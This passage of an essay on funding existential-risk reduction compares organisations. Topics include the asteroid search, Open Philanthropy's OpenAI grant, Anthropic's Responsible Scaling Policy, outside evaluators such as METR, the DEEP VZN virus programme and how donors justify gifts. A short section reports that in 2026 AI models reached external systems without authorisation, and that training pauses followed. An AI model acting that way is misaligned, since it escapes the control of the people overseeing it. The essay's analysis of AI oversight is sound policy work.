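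The asteroid search shows how much the first reason can justify. Suppose an impact would kill a billion people and a space agency would have an even chance of deflecting the asteroid. The search would then save about 66,000 lives in expectation over a century, at around $1,200 each. Discounting future lives at 8 per cent a year raises the cost to nearly $10,000 for the equivalent of a life saved today. A donor who can save a life for $5,000 through a health charity should prefer the charity. But American regulators value a life at $10 million, so the government should pay for the search even if it does not care about the next century.

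Co-benefits can also misdirect the work. A health ministry that wants to prevent ordinary flu will buy flu vaccine, which would do nothing against an engineered virus. If the ministry then says it is preparing for pandemics, its neglect of engineered viruses may become harder to see.

Baum accepts that some measures need people who care about the far future. His examples include very aggressive quarantine, giving up a dangerous technology altogether, and advanced refuges where some people could survive a global disaster. He thinks these are usually not the place to start. A specialist body is probably most valuable for such measures, because an agency that answers to today's voters has little reason to build a refuge it never expects to use.

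### How can outsiders influence a large organisation?

A private donor is very unlikely to improve a $5 billion programme by adding to its budget, but might improve it by changing how it spends the money it already has. Berger thought philanthropists could influence sums of government money much larger than their own donations in this way.

Suppose a health ministry spends $500 million a year on epidemics. A small group asks for $1 million to persuade it to move 1 per cent of that, or $5 million a year, to work on engineered pandemics. If the group has a 20 per cent chance of succeeding, and the change would last five years, it can expect to move $5 million in total. Say a dollar achieves 0.1 units of risk reduction in its old use and 0.5 in its new one, compared with 1 unit at a good specialist institute. The group's work can then be expected to add 5 million × 0.4 = 2 million units, twice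 as much as giving the $1 million to the institute.

That advantage disappears if the ministry had a 50 per cent chance of making the change anyway, because the group's counterfactual share then falls to 50 per cent. The advantage also depends on the new use being better than the old one, since bad advice from the group would make $5 million of someone else's work less effective.

Research helps most when officials would like to act but don't know what to do. NASA needed to know how many large asteroids there were before it could promise to find 90 per cent of them. A research institute can supply an estimate like this, or test a method, without any authority of its own.

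Advocacy is better suited to cases where people know how to solve a problem but lack the money. Shulman called the encouragement of government spending "highly successful for asteroids". Advocates deserve only part of the credit, however, because in 1994 astronomers had watched pieces of a comet hit Jupiter, which probably did more to convince politicians than any report. Advocates can have a proposal ready for when such an event makes people listen.

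Baum recommends what disaster planners call mainstreaming, which means adding protection to something people are already doing. For example, a town redrawing its building plans can include protection against hurricane storm surges. A group that wants hospitals to prepare for a severe pandemic will find it easier to change a review of emergency plans already under way than to get a new one started.

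Outsiders can also join the organisation. Jason Matheny, a former scholar at the Future of Humanity Institute, had written about several catastrophic risks. By 2013 he was a programme manager at IARPA, the research agency of the American intelligence services, and he later became its director. IARPA had sponsored a tournament in forecasting world events, and Shulman thought the winning methods might also help people estimate catastrophic risks. Few donors would have funded such a large tournament just to improve those estimates.

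A specialist can also join an agency on secondment, staying for a year or two before returning to their employer. This offers some of the same access with less commitment, and a donor can pay the salary. But a seconded specialist usually has less authority than a permanent official and may leave before a decision takes effect, so secondments are better for giving advice than for running a programme.

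Finally, a donor can share the cost of something new, such as by paying for the first year of testing airport waste water for unfamiliar viruses if the health ministry agrees to pay for the next four. Without that agreement, the ministry might use the donor's money to replace its own. A pilot that ends when the donor leaves has probably taught people something without changing the institution.

### Beckstead's change to the argument from astronomical stakes

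Bostrom argued that the far future matters enormously, and that the best way to improve it is to reduce existential risk. Beckstead's doctoral thesis, *On the Overwhelming Importance of Shaping the Far Future* (2013), defends the first claim but doesn't assume the second. An organisation doing ordinary good work might also make the whole future slightly better without making survival more likely.

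He distinguishes three kinds of benefit. Curing a child's blindness has the proximate benefit of giving the child a better life. It may also speed up development very slightly, since the child will grow up to be more productive. Other actions change the world's trajectory, meaning the course that wealth, technology, values and so on will follow over time. Edison's light bulb mostly sped up development, because someone else would have invented one. The American constitution changed the trajectory, because its drafters could easily have written a different document and it is now hard to amend.

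Let *V* be the value of the future if humanity survives and *r* the risk that it doesn't, so the expected value is (1 − *r*)*V*. Cutting the risk by *d* adds *d* × *V*. Raising *V* by a fraction *g* adds (1 − *r*)*g* × *V*. If *r* is 20 per cent, raising *V* by one part in a million is worth as much as cutting the risk by 0.00008 percentage points. The asteroid search cut the risk from impacts as large as the one that killed the dinosaurs by slightly more than that.

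However, making the future slightly better doesn't reduce existential risk. A charity that improves moral education might do a great deal of good in Beckstead's sense and still be a bad choice for someone whose aim is to prevent extinction or permanent collapse. It would reduce existential risk if it also made a catastrophe less likely, or if it prevented a permanent tyranny, because the definition of existential risk includes losing most of humanity's potential.

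If most possible futures are either close to ideal or close to worthless, nearly everything depends on avoiding the worthless ones, and Bostrom's rule of maximising the chance of avoiding existential catastrophe is a good guide. *Beyond Existential Risk* argues against this assumption, partly because different groups may divide the future's resources and some may use them much better than others. In reply to the worry that all other effects would fade over time, it suggests that values and institutions may become locked in during this century. If the paper is right, some donors should change their goal, but that doesn't show that ordinary charities are good at reducing existential risk.

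### Broad or targeted efforts?

Beckstead calls work broad if it relies on unforeseeable ripple effects, as improving education for talented young people does, and targeted if it aims at something specific, such as stopping an asteroid. The EA Forum's *Broad vs. narrow interventions* separates the number of steps between the work and its effect from the number of different routes to that effect, which Beckstead's distinction can conflate. Promoting peace could reduce existential risk by a great many routes, each with many steps, whereas bed nets save lives by one route with very few steps.

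Having many routes to lower risk makes work less likely to fail completely. If one route has a 10 per cent chance of working, ten independent ones give a 65 per cent chance that at least one will. But each extra step a route depends on makes it less likely to work, and a chain of five steps, each with a 50 per cent chance, succeeds only about 3 per cent of the time. Broad work usually has many routes and many steps, so the distinction between them doesn't tell a donor whether broad work is better.

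Supporters of broad work often appeal to history. In Beckstead's example, someone in 1500 reads about an imaginary telephone and wants people in the future to be able to communicate over long distances. Designing telephones would be useless, and this person would do better to teach or defend science. The writer Gwern Branwen imagined someone in 1500 who tries to prevent the end of the world by studying the Devil. Brian Tomasik thought someone in 1800 might have guessed correctly that peace and wisdom would be important, but not which specific problem would matter centuries later.

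These examples are persuasive about problems that are centuries away, but less helpful to someone who is worried about the next twenty years and can already study the dangerous technology. Toby Ord replies that most existential risk today comes from technologies developed since the middle of the twentieth century. Someone working on them now has much more evidence to work with than someone in 1500 did.

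Ord also argues that broad work receives tens of thousands of times more money than targeted work. If the value of an extra dollar falls in proportion to existing spending, broad work would have to be tens of thousands of times more important overall for an extra dollar to do as much good there. This is a strong objection to funding education in general, but a weaker one to funding neglected broad work, such as helping governments make better forecasts, which may receive less money than some targeted work.

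Wiblin (2016) concludes in *Making Sense of Long-Term Indirect Effects* that indirect effects are very important but very hard to estimate. He favours targeted work on existential risk, along with promoting peace and wisdom. That seems about right. He doesn't include economic growth, which many ordinary charities promote.

### Indirect effects may be small or harmful

A rough calculation suggests that growth alone is a weak way to reduce the risk. Suppose humanity has a 1 in 1,000 chance of extinction each year, as the British government's Stern Review of climate economics assumed, and that the danger ends once people have developed certain protective technologies. Reaching that point a year sooner would cut the total risk by about 0.1 percentage points.

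The world produces roughly $100 trillion a year. If a gift of $1 million to a very good charity raises output by $10 million, it brings everything forward by about three seconds, which lowers the risk by 1 in 10 billion. At the least favourable end of Sempere's range, AI safety research costs $1.25 billion to lower the risk by 0.01 percentage points, so $1 million would lower it about 800 times as much as the gift to charity. Both figures are guesses, but growth would have to reduce the risk far more than this to compete.

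Growth could also increase the risk. Baum notes that advances in biotechnology and closer connections between countries can make pandemics more dangerous, while better public health makes them less so. Faster growth brings both. It does harm if it brings the dangerous technology forward but leaves less time to prepare.

Greater wisdom and cooperation are more promising because they are less likely to produce new dangers. Shulman gave GiveWell some reasons to expect the risk of extinction to fall over time, including a long decline in violence and a rise in large-scale cooperation. A charity that strengthened those trends would help reduce the risk. But cooperation between two countries can help them build a weapon, and nobody can say how much a particular exchange programme reduces the chance of war.

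Beckstead admitted that no one knew how far the ripple effects of ordinary actions extend, or how positive they are. He also suggested that reducing existential risk could be the best option for influencing the distant future, since it doesn't depend on predicting how that future will turn out. His argument therefore gives donors a reason to investigate broad organisations, but little reason yet to prefer them.

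### A suspicious coincidence

Suppose a supporter of a malaria charity has long argued that it does more for today's poor than any other charity. The supporter then tells a donor who cares only about the far future that it is the best charity for that too. The donor should be suspicious, because the best charity for one purpose is rarely the best for a very different one, and the supporter may have chosen the conclusion before looking for reasons.

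Suppose 1,000 charities are scored on how much they help today's poor and how much they help the far future. If the scores are normally distributed with a correlation of 0.5, the best charity for the poor will be about 3.2 standard deviations above average on that measure, and we should expect it to be about 1.6 above average on the far future. About fifty of the charities would help the far future more. If each additional standard deviation triples the good a charity does, the best charity for the far future would help it about six times as much as the best charity for the poor would.

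Beckstead's reasoning shows how the rankings can differ. He came to think that, other things being equal, saving a life in a rich country might matter substantially more for the far future than saving one in a poor country, because richer countries innovate more. But saving a life costs much more in a rich country, and one can reject his claim for other reasons too. Still, anyone who takes indirect effects seriously should expect some uncomfortable conclusions. Someone who finds that these effects always favour the charities they already liked probably hasn't looked very hard.

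The supporter's best reply is that the same work sometimes advances both goals. A laboratory network that detects ordinary outbreaks quickly will often detect an engineered one quickly too. If the correlation in the example were 0.9, only about two of the thousand charities would reduce the risk more than the one that does most for the poor. So the supporter needs to explain what connects the two goals. They could start by arguing that healthier countries are more stable, but the donor would still want to know how much more stable, and why stability there affects the risk of extinction.

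Another reply is to make a weaker claim. Baum argues only that people will find the most popular protective measures easier to support, not that these measures reduce the risk most. A measure that does a tenth as much good per dollar but attracts a hundred times as much money still does ten times as much good overall. The suspicion applies to the claim that one option is best by two different standards. A government minister who lowers the risk of extinction while trying to protect voters doesn't have to make that claim.

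### Conditions that favour these organisations

An organisation with another purpose is the strongest candidate when the work needs powers or equipment that only it has, and someone already knows what to do with them. It helps if progress is easy to count, since the organisation can then report a success that its superiors understand. The work should also benefit people who can reward the organisation now, or at least burden them very little. A search for large asteroids meets all these conditions. A programme to detect new diseases meets most of them, though the people running it may need regular reminders to look for unusual ones.

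A specialist body is needed when nobody yet knows what should be done, because few agencies will pay someone to spend five years finding out. It is also needed when the extreme version of a problem calls for different work from the ordinary version. Better hospitals help in most epidemics, but if a virus might kill nearly everyone, someone has to consider how a few thousand people could stay isolated for years. And a specialist body can say things that would be awkward for an agency, such as that the agency's own rules are part of the problem. (Companies that build advanced AI have both the power to reduce a risk and an interest in work that adds to it, which makes them a harder case.)

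Reducing a risk often takes both organisations that focus on existential risk and organisations with another purpose. Someone has to notice the problem, work out a solution and persuade an organisation with the necessary authority to adopt it. A donor should find out which of these steps is missing. If a health ministry is willing to screen for engineered viruses but has no reliable test, the money should go to a group that can develop one. If the test exists but the ministry won't use it, giving that group another grant will achieve very little.

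## Can organisations that create a risk be well placed to reduce it?

A company that builds advanced AI can make its own models safer in ways that outsiders can't. Its staff can study a model during training, refuse to release it, or watch how customers misuse it after release. In May 2025 Anthropic tightened the safeguards on some of its models, using classifiers (separate programs that check questions and answers) to block help with chemical and biological weapons. A university researcher with a better classifier would still have had to persuade a company to use it.

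But the company also makes its money from its models. If it delays one, it can lose customers, investors and staff, and its competitors may not wait. It largely decides what outsiders learn about its mistakes. If it employs respected safety researchers, their reputation may help it recruit engineers and reassure politicians, so their work can speed up the development they are worried about.

Anyone who supports such a company therefore has to consider both how careful it is and what it will do with its extra size. A company that halves the danger of each model but builds three times as many increases the total danger.

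### What did Open Philanthropy get for $30 million?

In 2017 Open Philanthropy, a large funder, tried to reduce the risk from AI from inside OpenAI, then a nonprofit that mostly worked on advancing AI. Its *OpenAI general support* (2017) gives the reasons for recommending $30 million for OpenAI over three years, eight times as much as it recommended for MIRI over three years in the same year. Karnofsky, Open Philanthropy's executive director, joined OpenAI's board, where he and one other member would oversee OpenAI's work on safety and governance.

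Open Philanthropy expected most of the benefit to come from this partnership rather than from what the money paid for. If AI transformed the world within 20 years, it thought OpenAI would probably have far more influence than any organisation working only on reducing risk. It knew of only two organisations, OpenAI and DeepMind, that were clearly trying to build such AI, employed top researchers and were advancing the field. Karnofsky planned to visit OpenAI about once a week and encourage research on alignment and future policy problems.

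Hoffman (2017), in *An OpenAI board seat is surprisingly expensive*, wrote that Open Philanthropy's grant to OpenAI was larger than all its other AI safety grants combined. He argued that if the money still meant little to OpenAI, it must be getting something else, which he thought was a prominent funder's support for its claim to be a safety project.

One reply in *What happened to the OpenPhil OpenAI board seat* described Sam Altman, a co-founder of OpenAI, as keen for Open Philanthropy to join but relaxed about whether it did. If that is right, the grant probably did little to speed OpenAI up, which is a good reason to doubt that OpenAI exists because of it. The reply also suggests that Open Philanthropy could have got the seat with a smaller grant, and it fits Hoffman's suspicion that the funder's name mattered more than its money.

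Effects too small for anyone to measure could have made the grant excellent or terrible. At $100 million per 0.01 percentage points of existential risk, the price Zhang was comfortable with, $30 million should buy a reduction of 0.003 percentage points. If OpenAI was going to add one percentage point to the risk, Karnofsky had to lower that contribution by only 0.3 per cent to justify the grant. But if Open Philanthropy's support also helped OpenAI to recruit, and so raised its contribution by 0.3 per cent, that would have cancelled the benefit.

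The seat's effect is unclear. By early 2018 Karnofsky was one of four board members, according to OpenAI. According to another reply in the same discussion, he had made room for concerns about safety and governance and encouraged the other leaders to think about them, but it is hard to show what any one board member changes. He left the board in 2021.

Open Philanthropy had planned to ask whether the partnership had made a concrete difference to what OpenAI did, whether OpenAI was still a leading research group, and whether the two organisations still agreed on the main issues. These questions are sensible, but they don't directly cover whether the grant had added to the risk.

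### Anthropic's reason for existing

Dario Amodei and several colleagues left OpenAI and founded Anthropic in 2021. Anthropic's *Core views on AI safety* (2023) gives the need for safety research on frontier models, the most capable of their time, as a major reason the company exists. The most serious problems may appear only in systems close to human ability. Some safety methods also work only on large models. One is debate, in which AI systems argue with each other to help a human judge their answers. Anthropic also expects that, if future models are very dangerous, only experiments on large models will produce convincing evidence of it.

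Anthropic concluded that someone had to build an organisation that could work with large models and would put safety first. It recognised that research meant to improve safety could instead lead to the earlier release of dangerous technology.

The argument for access to frontier models is convincing, but access doesn't require a new company. Amodei and his colleagues already had it at OpenAI. To justify starting a company, they also needed to believe that existing ones would not give safety enough weight, and that a new one would keep giving it enough weight once it had investors and competitors.

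In *Anthropic*, Matuschak was unpersuaded mainly for this reason. He pointed out that the company's statement hardly discussed incentives, although its founders, funders and employees would all face enormous pressure to go faster. He also asked why other companies would pay attention to Anthropic's safety work.

Anthropic's early conduct is evidence for both sides. It trained the first version of its model Claude in the spring of 2022 and used it for safety research instead of releasing it, which probably lost it customers. It began to release Claude once the gap between Claude and the models already on sale had narrowed, so its restraint, though real, depended on what competitors were doing.

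Even a careful company adds to the total risk if it joins the others without making them safer. Suppose four companies each have an independent 2 per cent chance of causing a catastrophe. If a fifth joins with a 1 per cent chance, also independent, and the other four don't change, the chance of at least one catastrophe rises from about 7.8 per cent to 8.7 per cent.

| What the fifth company does | Total chance of a catastrophe |
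|---|---|
| Never exists | 7.8% |
| Joins the other four and changes nothing | 8.7% |
| Joins and makes each of the others an eighth safer | 7.8% |
| Takes the place of one of the others | 6.8% |
| Joins and makes each of the others a quarter more dangerous | 10.5% |

The fifth company is the safest of the five in every row where it exists, but its existence lowers the total risk only if it drives out a worse company or makes the others at least an eighth safer. So even if Anthropic is safer than OpenAI or Google, that doesn't show that founding it was a good idea. The question is slightly different for someone deciding whether to work at Anthropic now, because the company will exist whatever they decide.

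Anthropic has some evidence that it changed how other AI companies behave. It published its Responsible Scaling Policy, a set of rules for handling catastrophic risks, in September 2023. OpenAI and Google DeepMind adopted broadly similar frameworks within a few months, according to Anthropic (2026), and some companies now use similar classifiers against biological weapons. Legislators in California, New York and the European Union later began to require companies to publish such frameworks. This evidence is the best answer anyone has given to Matuschak's second question, although some of these changes would have happened without Anthropic, and adopting a framework doesn't necessarily make a company an eighth safer.

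### Why did Anthropic drop its pledge to pause?

The original policy also defined levels of capability in advance and attached safeguards to them. It became famous for committing Anthropic to stop developing more capable models if the safeguards were not ready. Anthropic dropped that commitment on 24 February 2026.

Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) cites a collective action problem. If one company paused and others didn't, the least careful companies would set the pace, and the one that paused would lose its ability to do safety research. The policy acknowledges that this scenario has not happened yet. An executive told TIME that it made no sense to "make unilateral commitments … if competitors are blazing ahead", according to Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development*.

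In the example above, the fifth company's departure would cut the total risk from 8.7 to 7.8 per cent if the other four didn't change. Each of them would have to become about an eighth more dangerous to cancel that out. This could happen if Anthropic's example keeps them careful, but saying so means predicting how particular companies would behave, and Anthropic has an obvious interest in making that prediction.

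Anthropic's more practical reasons are stronger. Its tests often couldn't show whether a model had crossed a threshold. Its models passed most of the quick tests of biological knowledge, so it could no longer argue that the risk was low. But passing didn't prove that the risk was high, and more powerful models were available by the time slower laboratory trials had finished. One company might also be unable to provide some of the safeguards that Anthropic had expected to need later. Anthropic cited a report by the research institute RAND, which said that protecting models against the most capable governments was "currently not possible".

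In *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, Williams and Freund of the Centre for the Governance of AI, which left FHI in 2021, write that they were critical of the new policy at first and then became more positive. They point out that a footnote in the old policy let Anthropic lower its safeguards if competitors didn't match them, so the promise had always been conditional. The old policy also gave Anthropic a reason to deny that a model had reached a threshold, since admitting it could mean an expensive delay. They prefer an honest statement of what the company will do to a promise it wouldn't keep.

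Many people had not realised that the promise was conditional. In a discussion of *Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, Karnofsky's defence of the change, one reader recalled that Anthropic employees had almost always described the policy as an explicit commitment that people should hold the company to. Karnofsky accepted in the defence that it had been easy to get this impression. He now works at Anthropic, led the rewriting of the policy, and is married to the company's president. In *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, Zvi thought that Anthropic had basically given up hard commitments, but that breaking them openly was better than breaking them silently later.

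Williams and Freund were less worried than others partly because they had never expected Anthropic to pause. I think this understates the loss, because a pledge to pause can reduce the risk without causing a pause. If a launch has to wait for a safeguard, the managers who want the launch will give the safeguard more staff. Anthropic says its old policy had this effect and led to better classifiers.

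The new policy keeps the existing safeguards but relies largely on a public list of goals for stronger ones. Anthropic grades its own progress towards these goals, and Anthropic (2026) reports that it had met two of them by April 2026. One was to launch ambitious research projects on security, which is much easier than completing them.

Anthropic has also retained some conditional promises about "highly capable" models, meaning roughly those that could double the speed of AI progress. A later version of its *Responsible Scaling Policy* commits it to delay such a model, if necessary, when it has clear evidence that no competitor will soon have one. It would also delay if all competitors with such models had strong safety measures that it had not yet matched. Neither promise applies when a careless competitor is close behind, which is when the temptation to cut corners is greatest. Anthropic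 says it can still pause in any circumstances, but it could already do so before it had a policy.

### The incidents and pauses of 2026

In the summer of 2026, AI companies' models reached external systems without authorisation. Training pauses followed, and OpenAI shelved the release of a new model, GPT-6.1 Astra.

These events count against the claim that knowledge and access are enough to make an organisation well placed to reduce a risk. The companies failed to keep their models under control, even though they knew more about them than anyone else did and had strong commercial reasons to control them, since few customers want a model that breaks into other people's computers. If the danger came from testing or training the models, the organisations best able to study it were also producing it.

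The pauses are better news, but they are weaker evidence of the companies' motives than one might hope. Suppose a company that gives safety real weight would pause after 90 per cent of such incidents, and a company that cares only about money would pause after 60 per cent because it fears lawsuits and new regulation. Someone who initially thought the two equally likely should be 60 per cent confident, after seeing a pause, that the company cares about safety. A pause before any incident, when a competitor was about to overtake, would be much stronger evidence.

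A company shouldn't get full credit for stopping a danger it started. If training a model adds 0.02 percentage points to the risk and pausing removes half of that, the company has still added 0.01 points. However, an employee who persuaded the company to pause may have done a great deal of good. This is the best argument for taking a safety job at an AI company, provided the job carries enough authority to bring about a pause and the next choice for the job would have been less likely to try.

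The pauses also weaken the case against a company pausing alone. If a company can stop part of its training and start again later, a temporary pause need not leave it unable to compete. This shows that companies have options between carrying on and giving up. It doesn't refute Anthropic's argument, because an open-ended pause would set a company back much further.

### Who checks the companies?

A donor who doesn't trust companies to judge themselves can fund outside evaluators. METR, a nonprofit that measures how well AI models can carry out long tasks by themselves, depends on donations and does not charge companies for its evaluations. Britain's AI Security Institute is part of the government and is funded by taxpayers. Both have tested models before release, but they rely on companies to give them access.

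Anthropic's revised policy sets a sensible standard for independent reviewers. They should have expertise in testing for dangerous capabilities, and their income and reputation should not depend entirely on AI companies. The reviewing organisation, its reviewers and their superiors must have no financial interest in Anthropic. The reviewers and their superiors must also have no family, romantic or household ties to anyone who works there.

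Under these rules, Karnofsky could not have reviewed OpenAI in 2017. Open Philanthropy disclosed that he lived with two OpenAI researchers, Dario Amodei and Paul Christiano, who were also technical advisers to Open Philanthropy, and that he was engaged to Amodei's sister Daniela. Friendship may make a board member more persuasive. But Open Philanthropy also had to decide whether OpenAI deserved more money, and Karnofsky, its director, was now partly responsible for how OpenAI was run.

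METR and the British institute meet the standard on money better than most, but a company could still refuse access to an evaluator that had embarrassed it, or allow too little time for a proper test. A company can also limit what an evaluator examines. An evaluator that can only question a finished model will learn less than one that can read the company's records of how it trained the model and what the model did during training.

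Anthropic's policy sometimes offers reviewers more than this. They would receive its risk report with almost nothing removed, and could publish their criticisms as long as they left out confidential details. But Anthropic is required to arrange such a review only if a model is highly capable *and* the public report omits so much that readers can't judge the risk for themselves, or if the Long-Term Benefit Trust, which oversees the company's mission, asks for one. The company explains that no well-established organisations yet do this kind of work. Williams and Freund reply that Anthropic could help create them by committing to use them.

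A safety review reduces risk only if the company acts on it. Suppose 10 per cent of new models are too dangerous to release, an evaluator detects 60 per cent of those, and companies act on half of its warnings. The evaluator then stops 3 per cent of all releases. Detecting every dangerous model would raise that to 5 per cent, while requiring companies to act on every existing warning would raise it to 6 per cent. Under Anthropic's policy, the chief executive and the officer responsible for the policy normally make the final decision. The board and the trust must also approve if the case for release depends heavily on the risks that other companies' models already pose.

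The effect METR and the British institute have had so far is also hard to measure. If a company delays a model after an outside test, its own staff may already have found the same fault. To claim credit for the delay, evaluators would need to show that they reported the fault first, or that the company had intended to ignore it. Donors could reasonably ask for a list of such cases, with dates.

### DEEP VZN, a search for dangerous viruses

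Organisations without shareholders can also create a risk they are trying to reduce. In May 2021 the United States Agency for International Development (USAID), the government's foreign aid agency, published *Discovery & Exploration of Emerging Pathogens* (2021), a call for applications to run a new programme known as DEEP VZN. The programme was to look for unknown viruses in wild animals in Africa, Asia and Latin America before they could infect people. USAID chose Washington State University to lead it, with a budget of $125 million over five years.

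Published figures for the programme's planned size differ. The Spokesman-Review's *Biden administration terminates WSU-led virus research program over risk concerns* puts it at more than 800,000 samples. Becker's Hospital Review's *US halts virus hunting research program amid concerns over outbreak risks* puts it at nearly half a million, from which researchers hoped to isolate at least 12,000 new viruses.

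Supporters thought that countries could prepare better if they knew which viruses existed in nature. Critics feared that a researcher might catch one in the field or in a laboratory and start the kind of pandemic the programme was meant to prevent. A catalogue of the most threatening viruses might also help someone cause a pandemic deliberately.

In December 2021 two White House officials privately advised the head of USAID to close the programme, according to BMJ Group. One was Jason Matheny, the former FHI scholar who had gone on to direct IARPA. Two Republican senators also objected. USAID began to wind the programme down in July 2023, before anyone had collected a sample, citing "the relative risks and impact of our programming". The university and its partners had spent about $7.6 million.

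Suppose each of the programme's 800,000 samples carried a one in 100 million chance of starting a pandemic. The total chance would be about 0.8 per cent. If there was a 20 per cent chance of a natural pandemic in the years when the results would be useful, the programme would have needed a one in 25 chance of preventing that pandemic to offset the risk it created. These numbers are invented, but they show that a risk too small for any field worker to notice could matter across the whole programme.

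There was little evidence that this kind of research prevented outbreaks. PREDICT, an earlier USAID programme, had found about 1,200 new viruses. GAO's *Virus Field Research* (2024), a review by the American government's audit office, found that such research helped people respond to outbreaks and was of some use in predicting them, but it was difficult to establish how far it prevented them. The balance looks worse still for someone concerned with extinction, because a natural virus is unlikely to kill everyone, while knowledge of many dangerous viruses might help someone design a worse one.

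The researchers reasonably replied that most samples would have come from dung and other sources that don't require catching an animal, and that the programme would have taught laboratories in five countries to work more safely. When the government later cut related research, a scientist quoted by Scientific American warned that such cuts can leave the world more vulnerable to pandemics.

The researchers also said that China would continue to look for new viruses under lower standards. This argument resembles Anthropic's about its competitors and has the same weakness. An American programme makes a Chinese one less dangerous only if it replaces some of the Chinese work or changes how the Chinese researchers do it, rather than simply running alongside it.

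Monitoring the viruses already circulating among people was also a safer way to get some of the same benefit. The leader of an earlier American-funded project in Thailand, where bats had repeatedly bitten researchers, still supported such monitoring after he came to think that hunting for unknown viruses was too dangerous. A funder could have compared DEEP VZN with this monitoring instead of with doing nothing. AI safety researchers can sometimes make a similar choice by testing a new safeguard on an existing model instead of training a more powerful one.

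USAID was much better placed to stop its programme than an AI company usually is to stop work on its main product. USAID had plenty of other work, and the officials and senators who objected earned nothing from the programme. Even so, the decision to end it came 19 months after the private warning. A company that decided to end its main product would lose most of its income. METR could publish a warning but couldn't cut off the company's funds.

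## How should the choice be made and justified?

Open Philanthropy published its reasons for recommending $30 million for OpenAI, so anyone can compare what it expected with what happened. Donors who write their reasons down are more likely to notice a missing step before they give, and can find out later whether their reasoning was any good. A justification should state:

1. the comparison class, and whether it included saving the money
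2. the theory of change and its weakest step
3. the marginal effect, such as a new post that the gift would pay for
4. the counterfactual share, and which other funders might have paid
5. the downside risk, even if the chooser thinks it is small
6. the evidence, including how long the chooser spent on it and what they couldn't see
7. any conflicts of interest, such as shares, friendships or past jobs
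8. what would change the decision, and when the chooser will check.

Someone giving $500 can cover all this in a paragraph, but a foundation giving $100 million should write much more, partly because a grant that large can change what everyone else in the field does.

### Dickens's choice of AI policy organisations

In *Where I Am Donating in 2024* (2024), Michael Dickens reviewed 28 organisations, most of which worked on AI policy, and explained in full how he would divide $40,000 in donations and why.

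He was most thorough about the comparison class, explaining why he put AI ahead of animal welfare and other existential risks, and policy ahead of technical research. His median guesses were that solving alignment would cost $100 billion and that the world would spend $1 billion, so a donation to research was unlikely to determine whether alignment was solved. His model made policy work about three times as cost-effective as research, but with other plausible inputs the ratio could fall below one or rise above a thousand. He admitted that he had chosen policy before he built the model, and that if the result had contradicted his choice, he would first have tried changing the model. This admission is unusually honest, and it means the model adds little support to the choice.

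His theory of change was to persuade the American government to stop the development of the most advanced AI. He wanted organisations that tried to persuade policymakers, concentrated on extinction, worked in the United States and needed money. Only three met all four conditions. He set aside the Future of Life Institute, which had a $400 million endowment, and liked the Center for AI Safety but thought it had enough money. He also saw large funders' dislike of protest groups as a reason to support them. He therefore considered the marginal effect and the counterfactual share qualitatively, but didn't estimate either for any organisation.

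Dickens's first choice was the AI Safety and Governance Fund, essentially one man who planned to test which messages about AI risk people find convincing. Dickens planned to give it only $5,000, because he didn't want to supply too much of its tiny budget. His second choice was PauseAI US, which organises protests, and he planned to give it $30,000.

Downside risk was the weakest part of Dickens's justification. He rejected Stop AI, a group that blocks traffic and office entrances, partly because its tactics might backfire. He thought it 55 per cent likely that the world would be better off without the Horizon Institute, which places people in government and think tanks. But he made no such estimate for PauseAI US, which was to get three-quarters of his money. A commenter on *where i am donating in 2024* argued that PauseAI US was especially bad at avoiding harmful actions, including deception,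 and that donations to it did more harm than good. The commenter may be wrong, but if Dickens had written down how much harm he expected, readers could have seen whether the two disagreed about the group's conduct or about how much such conduct matters.

He said that he spent one or two hours on each organisation, stopped as soon as he found a reason to reject it, and didn't show his drafts to the organisations. He also assumed that a group with poor public reports probably did poor work in private, which is a shaky inference for groups that work mostly through private meetings. He disclosed that he had friends at METR and Palisade Research, and said he might have ranked Palisade third instead of fourth if he hadn't been trying to avoid favouring his friends.

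Dickens published his 2024 choices before giving most of the money and invited readers to change his mind. A year later, he reviewed those choices in *Where I Am Donating in 2025* (Dickens, 2025). He had found better evidence than he expected that peaceful protests work, although it came from nationwide protests and not small ones like those he had funded. PauseAI US's protests had produced no large visible effect, which he had predicted and treated as weak evidence against them. He had also come to think its letter-writing campaigns, which he hadn't considered in 2024, might be its most important work. He may well be right, but a donor who can add new benefits afterwards will rarely conclude that a gift failed. He could have guarded against this in 2024 by naming a result, such as a number of meetings or sponsors for a bill, without which he would stop giving.

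### A choice between three candidates

Suppose a donor wants to reduce the risk from engineered pandemics. An established institute would use the gift for another study. A new body would use it to develop a cheap test for engineered viruses. A health agency would take on a specialist for a year, who might persuade it to change how it prepares for the worst outbreaks. The donor estimates the value of each gift as

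value = chance of success × gain × counterfactual share − expected harm.

The gain is in arbitrary units, with the institute's study worth 1 if it succeeds.

| | Chance of success | Gain | Counterfactual share | Expected harm | Value |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Established institute | 0.5 | 1 | 0.4 | 0.02 | 0.18 |
| New body | 0.15 | 6 | 0.7 | 0.20 | 0.43 |
| Agency with another purpose | 0.05 | 20 | 0.3 | 0.05 | 0.25 |

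The new body has the highest value by a clear margin, even though it will probably fail and is expected to do ten times as much harm as the institute. But if its chance of success is 0.08 instead of 0.15, its value falls to about 0.14 (0.08 × 6 × 0.7 − 0.20), and it drops from first to last.

Few people can tell an 8 per cent chance from a 15 per cent one. Suppose the donor bases the 15 per cent estimate on 20 similar projects, three of which succeeded. If the true rate were 8 per cent, three or more of the 20 would still succeed about a fifth of the time. The donor should therefore say where the estimate came from and what would change the decision. In this case, the new body would no longer rank first if its chance of success were below about 11 per cent, if other funders would have paid half the cost, or if the expected harm were above 0.38.

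Uncertainty about the chance is not a reason to choose something else. If 8 per cent and 22 per cent are equally likely, the average is still 15 per cent and the new body is worth 0.43. The range matters because it shows whether further investigation is worthwhile. A donor who could find out which figure was right would choose the new body if it was 22 per cent, for a value of 0.72, and the agency if it was 8 per cent, for a value of 0.25. The average of these values is 0.49, compared with 0.43 without investigating, so the donor could spend up to about 12 per cent of the gift on finding out.

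Very large estimates are usually too optimistic and need shrinking. If the donor has overestimated the benefits of all three by the same proportion, the order changes only when the true benefits are less than about 45 per cent of the estimates. The agency then overtakes the new body, because the expected harm doesn't shrink with the benefits.

The written justification could be short, as in this example. The donor compared three organisations and chose the new body, which will develop a test that two hospitals have agreed to try. The gift pays for an engineer, and there is a 30 per cent chance that a foundation would have paid instead. Three of 20 similar projects have worked. Publishing the method might help someone evade the test. The donor's sister works at the new body. If neither hospital is using the test in 18 months, the next gift will go to the agency.

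### Can hits-based giving be held to account?

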